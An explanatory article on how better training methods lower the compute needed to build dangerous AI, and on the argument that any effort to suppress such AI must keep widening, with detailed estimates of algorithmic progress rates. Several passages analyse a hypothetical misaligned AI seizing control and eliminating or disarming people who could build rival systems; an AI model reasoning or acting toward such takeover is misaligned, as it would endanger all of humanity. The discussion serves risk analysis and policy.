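# How better algorithms shrink the compute needed to train dangerous AI

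## The argument that suppression must keep widening

The computation needed to train an AI system of a given ability falls over time as researchers find better methods. Several writers on AI risk conclude that anyone trying to prevent dangerous AI systems from being built would have to stop a growing number of people. At first, only a handful of companies with enormous data centres could build such systems. Some years later a university laboratory could do it, then a small firm, and eventually, if nothing halts the trend, a person with a good home computer. This is a problem for governments that might one day agree to halt AI development. It is also a reason why a powerful AI with hostile aims might not leave humanity alone after beating every serious competitor, since any of the survivors could build another powerful AI.

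### Training compute and better methods

A modern AI model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training program sets the weights by giving the network examples, usually text, measuring how badly it predicts them, and adjusting every weight slightly to improve the next prediction. Each arithmetic operation in this process, such as an addition or a multiplication, is one FLOP, and the total is the model's training compute. Computing speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s.

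A rule of thumb for language models puts the cost at six FLOP for each weight and each token, a token being a word or a piece of one. A model with 100 billion weights that trains on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The H100, a widely used AI chip from the company Nvidia, performs roughly 10^15 FLOP/s at full speed, so a single one would need 38 years. A thousand of them would need two weeks, or in practice more than a month, because chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data. The largest models take far more than this. About thirty had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4 being the first, according to MIRI's *Summary* of a draft treaty on AI. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit whose staff have long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone.)

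Developers pay for all this because it has worked. More compute allows more weights and more examples, and prediction error falls so regularly as compute grows that developers can forecast the error of a large training run from several small ones. Lower error has brought abilities that people care about, such as answering exam questions or writing software. A plausible reason is that a network predicting the next line of a proof or a program does better if it can work out what the line ought to be. The regular fall in error has been observed in the models trained so far, but no theory guarantees that it will continue.

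Besides using more compute, researchers have found better training procedures, better ways to choose and clean the training text, and better network designs, such as the transformer, which nearly all large language models now use. Researchers can measure the effect of these improvements by comparing how much training compute models need in different years to reach a fixed capability level, such as a given test score or prediction error. Algorithmic progress is any improvement in methods or data that reduces this amount.

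The relation is simple to write down. Say the old methods need C₀ FLOP to reach some capability level, and after t years each FLOP does the work that g(t) FLOP did under the old methods. Training compute multiplied by g(t) is the effective compute, and the model reaches the level when its effective compute equals C₀. The training compute it needs is then

C(t) = C₀ / g(t).

If g triples every year, the requirement halves about every seven and a half months and falls by a factor of 59,000 in ten years. The formula assumes that a new method helps small training runs as much as large ones, which may not be true.

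A developer can use a gain in algorithmic efficiency to build a better model for the same money or to match last year's ability for less. The argument about suppression concerns the falling cost of a given ability, although news coverage of AI is mostly about better models. Cheaper and faster chips also bring a given ability within more people's reach, but they increase the compute that a sum of money buys, while better algorithms reduce the compute needed. The two effects multiply, so it helps to consider them separately.

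### Who would do the suppressing

States are the obvious candidates to enforce suppression. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the full text of a draft treaty that MIRI later summarised. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop everyone, themselves included, from building artificial superintelligence, defined as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The halt would last until someone could build it safely, which might take decades. The coalition would track AI chips, inspect the facilities that house them, control their export, and sanction countries that refused to join. As a last resort, MIRI describes narrow cyber or military operations against facilities, with duties to limit collateral harm, to give reasons in public, and to stop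 once the dangerous work stops.

The other candidate is a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend. *AGI Ruin*, an essay by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that almost any goal gives a capable system reason to take control of resources and get rid of anyone who could interfere. A second AI of similar power with different goals would be the worst interference, so people who can build one are a danger to the first AI even if they could do nothing to it themselves. Scher and colleagues also mention this motive. They write that AIs might drive humanity extinct as a side effect of pursuing something else, or intentionally, for example "to prevent humans from making powerful competing AIs". They give this example in a parenthesis and do not argue for it.

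These two suppressors would face the same problem with different motives. A coalition of governments wants to protect the people whose computers it might have to inspect, and it wants them to keep using today's AI. Each extension of its reach takes more money and restricts more liberty, so at some point it may decide to stop. An AI that is indifferent to people has no such reason to hold back. If it had the power, which is a separate and large assumption, it might find killing or disarming several billion computer owners easier than monitoring them.

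A coalition of governments and a ruling AI would also need to prevent different things. The governments must prevent any system that could overpower humanity, and the capability needed to do that stays roughly constant unless defences improve. The ruling AI must prevent only systems that could threaten it. If it has had ten years of growth, a newcomer trained at home may be no threat to it, even though the same newcomer would have been a catastrophe for an unprotected world. The coalition can also lift its restrictions once researchers have learned to make superintelligence safe, whereas an AI that wants no rival has no comparable point at which it could stop.

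### The argument in five premises

Nobody has published the argument in exactly the form below, but all its parts appear in the literature. Stating them separately shows where the argument could fail.

1. The training compute needed for a fixed capability level falls over time.
2. It keeps falling after the suppressor has stopped the frontier projects, meaning those that train at or near the largest scale of their time.
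3. It does not level off above the hardware that ordinary people own.
4. Anyone able to train a dangerous system is a danger that the suppressor must prevent.
5. No other measure does the job instead.

If all five premises hold, suppression must extend to ever smaller projects and eventually to most people who own a computer. "Must" here means that suppression would otherwise fail, so a government could accept every premise and still decide that suppression isn't worth it.

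The first premise has the best support because researchers can measure it, but only for abilities that some model already has. Applying it to AI that could overpower humanity means extrapolating from a starting point that is itself a guess. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities.

Suppression itself could affect whether premise 2 holds. Past progress happened while large, rich, competing AI companies had the researchers and the chips for experiments. Without those companies, the decline in required compute might nearly stop, or it might continue in universities and among hobbyists, who would still have access to all the methods published so far.

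The third premise concerns how far the compute requirement can fall. There is presumably a minimum amount of computation needed to train a dangerous AI, and the dispute is over whether a home computer could supply it. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so most of the gap between a large cluster and a home computer comes from the number of chips. A cluster of 10,000 H100s has 30,000 to 100,000 times the capacity of one home computer. If the requirement fell threefold every year, it would close that gap in about ten years. This figure is a calculation from three assumptions rather than a forecast: that 10,000 chips would be enough to train a dangerous system today, that the home user trains for as long as the large project did, and that the rate of decline holds throughout.

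Premise 4 makes two claims, that some of the people able to build such a system would do it, and that the result would matter. The first becomes more plausible as the number of capable people grows, even if hardly any of them are reckless. Suppose each capable owner has a one-in-a-million chance per year of building a dangerous AI, independently of the others. With ten capable owners, the probability that a year passes without one being built is 99.999 percent. With a million owners, it is 37 percent. Builders also need skill as well as a computer. Scher and colleagues think that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research, though following a method that others have worked out presumably takes less skill than inventing it. The two suppressors differ on the second claim, that a small project's AI would matter, because, as explained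 above, a latecomer could be deadly to humanity but trivial to an AI that is far ahead.

Premise 5 covers everything that might let a suppressor stop widening its suppression. The suppressor could try to end research on better algorithms, cut off the supply of chips, or build defences strong enough that a rogue system does limited harm. If one of these works well enough, the suppressor can leave the smaller projects alone.

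The five premises don't specify how soon home computers will be able to train dangerous AI, which may matter more to governments than anything else. A coalition that needs thirty years to make AI safe is in serious trouble if home computers become sufficient in ten. If that takes sixty years, the argument is still sound, but the coalition will have made AI safe before it needs to extend suppression to home computers.

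### From a quip to a timetable

The earliest well-known version of the argument is a joke with a serious point. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), written for an academic collection on global catastrophes, Yudkowsky proposed a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", named after the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every couple of years. In his version, "the minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world drops by one point" every eighteen months. He did not base these numbers on measurements or claim to.

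The quip was about hardware, though later retellings tend to blur this. The sentence before it states that more available computing power lowers the theoretical sophistication needed to develop AI, without making friendly AI any easier to develop. The 2008 version therefore has growing compute substituting for insight, while the present argument has growing insight substituting for compute. Both assume that the two inputs can replace each other over a wide range, and in both the minimum capability needed to build AI falls. Under the 2008 version a suppressor should watch chip factories, and under the present one, published papers as well.

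The same chapter contains an argument closer to premise 4. Yudkowsky sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. He argued that a strategy needing only a majority can work as long as no single defector can cause a global catastrophe, but that giving up a dangerous technology altogether tends to require everyone's cooperation, which he called impossible. If no protector can stop people from building one AI after another, he argued, someone will eventually build a dangerous one, just as dealing through a deck of cards eventually turns up the ace of clubs. He thought this case unlikely because he expected that the first mind past some threshold of intelligence would probably settle the outcome for everybody.

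He was no more hopeful about legislation. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science journalist John Horgan quotes him as saying that he could not see how any law he might reasonably decree would delay AI for very long "on a planet where computers are already ubiquitous". He made exceptions only for literally magical powers and an utterly unshakeable regime.

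By June 2022 the argument included algorithms. *AGI Ruin* is a list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with human-level ability across the board. In the fourth item, Yudkowsky argues that humanity cannot simply decide not to build AGI, because the chips are everywhere and people constantly improve and publish the algorithms. He writes that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to, followed by "increasingly weak actors with a smaller and smaller fraction of total computing power". If all the powerful actors hold back together, he argues, they only postpone the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software stops completely worldwide. He gives no data for either number, and both are best read as his sense of the pace. The exception for a complete halt matters more, because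 by including it he concedes that premise 2 could be false if the world tried hard enough to make it so.

The essay's usual example of what a suppressor would have to do is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that do most AI training. Yudkowsky says he does not advocate this and calls it a mild overestimate of the power the task requires. He thinks milder measures would fail because another developer would always follow. In his account, if the leading company were stopped, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world six months later, and if Facebook were stopped too, "some eager open-source collaborative" would do it within a year. Each step widens the group that must be stopped, though the sequence ends well short of ordinary computer owners.

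A year later he had turned the idea into a policy proposal. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, his March 2023 essay for *TIME*, called for a ceiling on the computing power that anyone, including militaries, may use to train an AI system. Governments would lower the ceiling over the coming years to make up for more efficient training algorithms. A government that takes premises 1 and 2 seriously has reason to adopt a falling ceiling, and the proposal in effect accepts that the restrictions must keep widening for as long as the halt lasts.

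In November 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated how quickly suppression would have to widen, both to more countries and to smaller chip clusters. If the United States paused alone, they estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A pause by both countries without global enforcement would last until the next developer arrived, probably a couple of years later. On historical trends, the training compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, so the size of chip cluster that inspectors must watch also has to shrink threefold each year to keep the same assurance about what anyone can build. If that continued without interruption, "widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous", and watching data centres would no longer be enough.

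They add that a steady decline in the compute needed would at least give the coalition plenty of warning. They worry more about a sudden improvement worth several years of ordinary progress, or a completely different approach to AI that needs little compute. Either could let someone train dangerous AI without inspectors catching it, before the coalition had lowered its compute limits.

They reject the argument's conclusion. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and say that doing so would certainly not be morally desirable. Their treaty would instead restrict research on better algorithms, to make premise 2 false by law, and MIRI says that its computing limits are meant to exclude most household and personal use. They therefore use the argument as a reason to act early and to restrict research rather than home computers. How long such a coalition could wait depends on the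 threefold rate, which is based on language models that people trained while nobody was trying to stop them.

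## How the fall in required compute is measured

Scher and colleagues assume that the required compute falls threefold a year, but the many other estimates differ widely. Anson Ho surveyed the literature in a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, and found error bars that stretch from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The gap between a cluster of 10,000 H100s and a home computer would take more than a century to close at the lowest rate and two years at the highest. Ho commits only to "several times per year", and even that depends on how researchers measure the fall.

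### Gains, halving times and annual factors

The basic measure is a new method's compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old method needs to match the new one's performance, divided by the compute the new one uses. Suppose the old method takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP to reach a certain test score and the new one takes 2 × 10^23. The gain is 3, and the new training run has an effective compute of 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Effective compute must be stated relative to a baseline, because the same model has more of it relative to the methods of 2020 than to those of 2024.

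Some gains have a single known cause. In 2022 a team led by Jordan Hoffmann showed that developers had been dividing their compute inefficiently between adding weights and adding training text. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, calculate that the better division cut the compute needed to reach a given loss (the usual measure of prediction error) by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models of the time. The factor varies with the size of the model. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which one design saves a tenth of the compute at 10^20 FLOP but is four times as efficient at 10^25. Each gain is therefore specific to a method and a scale, which a single yearly figure doesn't show.

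If the gain g(t) doubles at a steady pace, the earlier formula C(t) = C₀ / g(t) becomes

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

where h is the halving time, in the same units as t. Many studies report an annual factor instead, meaning how many times less compute the same level takes after a year. An annual factor of a corresponds to a halving time of 12 / log₂(a) months. A twofold yearly fall is a halving time of 12 months, a threefold fall is 7.6 months and a tenfold fall is 3.6 months.

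Small differences in the halving time make a large difference over several years. The required compute takes ten years to fall a thousandfold if it falls twofold a year, a little over six years at threefold, and three years at tenfold.

### Drawing a line through the cheapest models

One way to estimate the halving time, which Ho calls "lines on a graph", is to pick a capability level and collect the release dates and training compute of the models that have reached it. Researchers then look at how quickly the lowest training compute needed to reach that level has fallen.

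Suppose the level is a score of 70 percent on some test. The first model to reach it comes out in January 2022 and took 8 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Another developer reaches it a year later with 2 × 10^23 FLOP, and a third does so in January 2024 with 1 × 10^23. A model from the summer of 2023 also scored 70 percent, using 5 × 10^23 FLOP, but the researchers leave it out because an earlier model had needed less. They plot the other three with compute on a logarithmic scale, on which a constant halving time makes a straight line. The first model's compute is 3 halvings above the third's, and the second's is 1 halving above it. The best-fitting line drops 1.5 halvings a year, so the required compute halves every 8 months, or falls by a factor of about 2.8 each year.

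The slope of such a line is the catch-up rate, which is the rate of decline in the minimum compute needed to reach an already achieved level of ability. The method assumes very little. It does not require specifying how ability grows with compute, because it compares compute at a single level of ability.

The line often rests on only three or four points, so one wrong value can change the result considerably. Suppose the third developer kept its figures secret, outsiders guessed 1 × 10^23, and the true figure was half that. The correct line would then fall by two halvings a year, and the annual factor would be 4 instead of 2.8. Real data can produce much larger distortions. Ho reports that the method has on occasion produced rates of 30,000-fold a year, and once 5^12, which is about 244 million. He discards such results as obvious outliers and uses the median of many lines. That is reasonable,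 but these results are also a reason to put less trust in the method's believable estimates.

### Fitting a scaling law that includes time

The other approach uses all the models, including those that took a lot of compute to train and those that never reached the chosen level. It starts with a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's loss to its size, training data or compute. Researchers add the date to the equation and find the constants that best fit the models' recorded results.

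The simplest such law is

L = K × C^(−a) × e^(−bt)

where L is the loss, C is training compute, t is the time in years, and K, a and b are constants to estimate. The constant a describes how much more compute helps, and b how much the passing of time helps when compute stays the same.

Three invented models are enough to solve it. Two come from the same year, one trained with 10^22 FLOP to a loss of 3.00 and the other with 10^24 FLOP to a loss of 2.38. A hundred times the compute cut the loss by about a fifth, so a is 0.05. The third model came out two years later and reached a loss of 2.70 with 10^22 FLOP, which means two years of better methods lowered the loss by 10 percent at the same compute. The older methods would have needed 8.2 times the compute to get the same reduction, because 8.2^(−0.05) is 0.9. An 8.2-fold gain in two years is 2.9-fold a year, or a halving time of just under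 8 months.

The result depends heavily on a. If its true value were 0.07, the same 10 percent would be worth only a 4.5-fold increase in compute, and the annual factor would drop from 2.9 to 2.1. Estimates of a from real data are often uncertain because the largest models also tend to be the newest, so a low loss could be due to either size or date.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used a fuller version. Their starting point is the law from Hoffmann's team:

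L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became. The other letters are constants. To account for progress over time, the formula uses an effective model size and an effective amount of data in place of N and D, and both grow exponentially from year to year. A model from 2023 with a billion weights therefore counts as a larger model from 2015.

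Because training compute is about 6 × N × D, the growth of the two effective quantities adds up to the growth of effective compute. If T_N and T_D are their doubling times, the doubling time T_C of effective compute satisfies

1 / T_C = 1 / T_N + 1 / T_D.

For example, if effective size doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months. The compute needed to reach a fixed loss would then halve every 8 months.

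### The first estimates, from images to text

The early measurements concerned image recognition. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, re-implemented popular open-source image classifiers and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the best system of 2012. By 2019 the compute required had fallen 44-fold, halving roughly every 15 or 16 months. The researchers trained the models themselves, so they could apply the line method without estimating anyone else's compute.

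In 2022, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu fitted a scaling law to image recognition models and found that the required compute halved every 9 months, faster than the earlier estimate. They also estimated how much each factor contributed to better performance, using Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing a joint result among its contributors. They attributed 25 to 70 percent of the improvement to algorithms, 30 to 55 percent to added compute and 10 to 30 percent to added data. These ranges are wide, probably because the three factors changed at the same time and their effects are hard to separate.

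Ho and colleagues gathered more than 400 language models evaluated on three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and one called the Penn Treebank. About 231 had all four values used in the equation: loss, publication date, number of weights and amount of training data. The models date from 2012 to 2023, and their training compute spans more than eight orders of magnitude. The main analysis kept at most three models from each paper so that no single project would dominate.

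To choose an equation, the team then tested about 90 variants by leaving out part of the data and checking how well each variant predicted it. In the preferred variant, the required compute halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a fall by a factor of about 2.7 a year. Even at that pace, the team found that added compute had contributed more to the improvement of language models over the period than better algorithms had.

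A later version of the paper widened the interval to between 2 and 22 months, which changes the range of annual factors from 1.8–5.3 to 1.5–64. The narrower interval assumes the preferred equation is correct and allows only for noise in the data. The wider one also allows for doubt about the equation, because several others predicted the left-out models almost as well. In some of those, progress changes how steeply loss falls with compute, so large models gain more than small ones. The evidence therefore only slightly favors a uniform gain over one that grows with scale, although the difference matters greatly to anyone with little compute.

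### Newer estimates

Loss on old collections of text is a loose proxy for the abilities that might make an AI dangerous. Test scores are a closer one, but within a few years the best models answer nearly every question correctly, and the test can no longer measure further progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) addresses this by putting many tests on one common scale, so that researchers can compare models that were never given the same test. It found higher algorithmic gains than the earlier work did, though the results are broadly in line. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses the same approach.

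A single comparison between models can also show how fast the required compute is falling. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020, yet it does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. One can estimate how much compute the older methods would have needed to do equally well from the scores of the GPT models in between. The Epoch AI essay estimates from this comparison that the required compute fell by a factor of two to five each year.

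Patel and Han made a more controlled attempt in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (September 2026). They took one published model recipe and one public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of the two, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 text, using up to 10^19 FLOP per run. They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests because loss is not comparable between models trained on different text. Over the six years, better data gave a gain of 12.0 and better model recipes gave 3.7.

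If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, coincidentally the same figure that Hernandez and Brown found for images. Over six years, that is 1.9-fold a year, which is slower than the other recent estimates. This may be because the runs were tiny by commercial standards and the recipes contained only what developers had made public. It may also be because the experiment covered only pre-training, the first and general stage of training on large amounts of data, and not post-training, the later stage that shapes a model for particular tasks.

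Ho's best guess, which includes post-training, is that required compute falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. He cautions that his guess could easily change. He believes progress is fast, despite the poor data, because different methods give rates of several times a year. Figures from AI companies on computer vision and remarks by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, are also consistent with fast progress.

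He also gives a reason to doubt the tenfold yearly rate. Almost six years separate GPT-2 from DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, so at that rate the newer model's methods should be about a million times as efficient, but the two designs don't look different enough for that. Better training data may account for much of the difference, as the experiment by Patel and Han would suggest. A few methods whose gains grow with scale may also account for much of it, and a paper by Gundlach and colleagues supports this explanation.

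| Estimate | What it covers | Annual factor | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | 15–16 months |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | Image recognition | 2.5 | 9 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 8.4 months |
| GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b compared | One exam, 2020–2025 | 2–5 | 5–12 months |
| Patel and Han, 2026 | Small pre-training runs, 2019–2025 | 1.9 | 13 months |
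| Ho's judgement for Epoch AI, 2026 | All training of language models | 10 (2–50) | 3.6 months (2–12) |

The last row is a judgement based on many studies, including some from the other rows, so it is not an independent measurement. The threefold rate that Scher and colleagues use is well within Ho's range, towards the slow end.

### Why the numbers are weak

Parker Whitfill has raised an objection to one of Ho's papers that Ho himself calls potentially devastating. The paper assumed that the quality of methods depends only on the date, so that every laboratory in a given month has equally good algorithms and data, which is false. If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best methods, their models will have a low loss for both reasons, but an equation that includes only compute and date will attribute the whole advantage to compute. In the three-model example above, this is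 the mistake of taking a to be 0.07 when it is really 0.05, and it makes algorithmic progress look slower than it was. If the laboratories with less compute have the better methods, progress looks faster than it was. Whitfill argues that the bias could be large in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than Ho's paper estimated.

Nearly all these studies omit post-training, which now includes large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 have roughly the same pre-training loss, but their capability scores are 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). A study that measured only loss would show no progress between them.

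Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measures how much improvement pre-training loss misses, using reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with equal pre-training loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index still rose 52 percent as fast as they did for the best open models overall, with a confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. About half of the recent improvement in open models would therefore not show up in their loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the same holds for the leading companies' closed models.

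Including post-training would not necessarily raise the estimates, because reinforcement learning also takes compute, and developers publish little about how much. A researcher who counts the better scores from post-training but only the compute used in pre-training will overstate the gain in efficiency. Distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one, causes a similar problem. The second model can take very little compute to train, but only because compute has already been used to train the first.

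Test scores can also mislead because developers may tune a model to well-known tests and gain little elsewhere, which would make measured progress faster than real progress. Ho expects the effect to be modest, because models that do better on tests tend to do better on other work, but he says he can't quantify it.

These faults bias the estimates in different directions, so nobody can simply correct for them and arrive at the true rate. The evidence that required compute has fallen is much stronger than the evidence for any particular halving time. Even the slower estimates in the table imply a fall of about fortyfold or more over six or seven years. But a government making plans would want to know whether required compute falls by a factor of 2 or 10 each year, and the studies give little help with that.

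### The acceleration of 2026

Outsiders seldom see the companies' own measurements, but in November 2026 OpenAI published some. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released the company's record of pre-training loss and proposed that developers adopt loss as a common measure for safety rules. He calls it log-perplexity. It is the average, over all tokens in a text, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69.

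OpenAI tested its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

Most of the recent fall came suddenly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models by release date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The multiple depends on how one draws the lines, and METR gives a range of about four to ten, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och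 kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

The graph plots loss against date, but algorithmic progress is measured by the compute needed to reach a fixed loss. A company can lower its loss by finding better methods, using more compute, or both, and all three would produce the same curve. The graph therefore doesn't show that algorithmic progress became seven times faster.

If loss on OpenAI's code responded to compute as in the invented example above, with a = 0.05, effective compute grew roughly 1.6-fold a year before the break and 45-fold a year after it. With a = 0.1, the figures would be roughly 1.3-fold and 7-fold. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the right value, and the calculation ignores any loss that no model could remove. Both sets of figures combine the effects of added compute and better methods. If OpenAI's pre-training compute had grown tenfold in the year after the break, for example,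 the 45-fold figure would leave a 4.5-fold gain from algorithms and data, and the 7-fold figure would leave none.

Public information about OpenAI suggests a mixture of causes. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) recalls that the company had struggled for two years to scale up pre-training. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of improvements and caught up on delayed increases in compute, all within a few months. gw presents this as the explanation that others should have to beat, without claiming to know that it is true. If it is right, the steep line reflects how fast OpenAI cleared its backlog, and the average since GPT-4 is a better guide to the rate of research.

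A METR researcher who posts as Tenobrus puts more weight on methods. Tenobrus says that gains in compute efficiency, as opposed to the sheer amount of compute, are a very large component of the acceleration in AI research (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). The remark includes no figures for OpenAI's models, so it does not settle the division between methods and compute either.

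Pre-training algorithms can improve even when loss stays flat, because newer models may need less compute to reach the same loss. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which was released almost three years earlier. If GPT-5.2 reached that loss with a tenth of GPT-4's compute, algorithms improved rapidly over those years by the definition used here, and OpenAI used the gains to make its models cheaper.

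Part of the curve's shape could be an artefact of the measurement. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change may have made later models look worse than they were and hidden some early progress. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the measurement explains the curve's shape. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small sample of text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that loss would be easy to manipulate if regulators relied on it. For example, a model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have an infinite perplexity.

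Techkoll reports that two other measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index, did not start rising faster at the corresponding time. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, such as written reasoning, and that improvement in this skill had kept test scores rising while loss stayed flat.

Anthropic responded to OpenAI on 4 December with its own loss curve, published in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was flat. The two companies used different text, so their loss values are not comparable. The difference in shape is still some evidence that the sharp break in OpenAI's curve came more from the company's own circumstances than from a discovery that the whole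 industry shared.

The companies could resolve most of this. Davidson guesses that they measure their algorithmic gains every few months, since they need the figures to decide which methods to adopt. He urges them to publish such data. OpenAI would only need to publish the training compute behind each point on its curve, or the loss that its 2023 training recipe reaches with 2026 levels of compute.

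## How quickly others reach a capability that already exists

A company's loss curve shows how fast its own best models improve, but anyone trying to stop dangerous AI from being trained has more reason to worry about the developers who follow. Once one developer reaches a capability, others usually reach it later with less compute. Over the past few years, the compute needed to match an existing capability seems to have fallen much faster than threefold a year.

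### Catch-up and frontier progress

The catch-up rate concerns only abilities that some model already has. Frontier progress is what better algorithms contribute to abilities that no earlier model had. Measuring frontier progress involves estimating, for example, how much compute 2020 methods would have needed to produce the best model of 2026. Nobody has trained a model that capable with 2020 methods, so researchers train small models with the old methods and extrapolate.

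Followers know that the capability is possible, often know roughly how the pioneer achieved it, and may be able to train on the pioneer's outputs. These advantages should make catch-up faster than progress at the frontier. This isn't certain, because if extra compute alone brings little improvement at the frontier, a better algorithm there could have the same effect as an enormous increase in compute.

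Which rate a suppressor should use depends on whether anyone has already built dangerous AI. If a coalition halts development before that happens, the people it must stop would have nothing to copy and no proof that their approach works, so the coalition should use the rate of frontier progress. If a company built such a system before the halt, or someone broke the treaty and succeeded, the catch-up rate applies to everyone else. The catch-up rate also applies to the would-be rivals of a misaligned AI that has taken over, because its existence proves that such systems can be built. Unlike today's followers, however, those rivals couldn't train on the leading system's outputs unless it let them.

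### Sixteenfold or sixtyfold a year

In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher, the first author of the draft treaty, applied the line method to models released between March 2023 and September 2025. He took training compute from Epoch AI's database, correcting a few entries he believed were wrong. He took scores from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The index averaged ten tests at the time. About 80 models had usable figures for both compute and score. Scher drew a separate line for every fifth point on the index.

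Twelve scores had enough models to fit a trend line. At the median, the compute needed to reach a score fell 16-fold a year, halving every 2.9 months. Scher also averaged the lines, giving more weight to those he trusted more, and got a 57-fold fall a year, which he rounds to 60, with a halving time of two months. Drawing on earlier studies as well, he estimates a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

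A month earlier, the draft treaty had used a figure of threefold a year. Scher now thinks he should have known this was too low, because it was based only on pre-training. At 20-fold a year, the gap between a cluster of 10,000 H100s and a home computer would close in less than four years, instead of about ten at threefold.

As a check, he compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion weights and trained on 18 trillion tokens, which comes to 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP with a tenth added for post-training. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, did better on the tests but took only 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, about an eleventh as much. It needed less compute because it is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights on any one token. If the compute needed falls 57-fold a year, an elevenfold fall should take 7.1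 months, so the pair fits the trend well, though it is only one pair from one company.

### Objections to the estimate

The twelve slopes ranged from about 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year, and a reader who commented on the study took this spread as evidence that the method is unreliable. The steepest line begins with Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score with far less compute. xAI had most likely used extra compute to make up for weaker methods; nobody had discovered a tenfold better algorithm in that week. Leaving out this line cuts the weighted average from 57-fold to about 25-fold.

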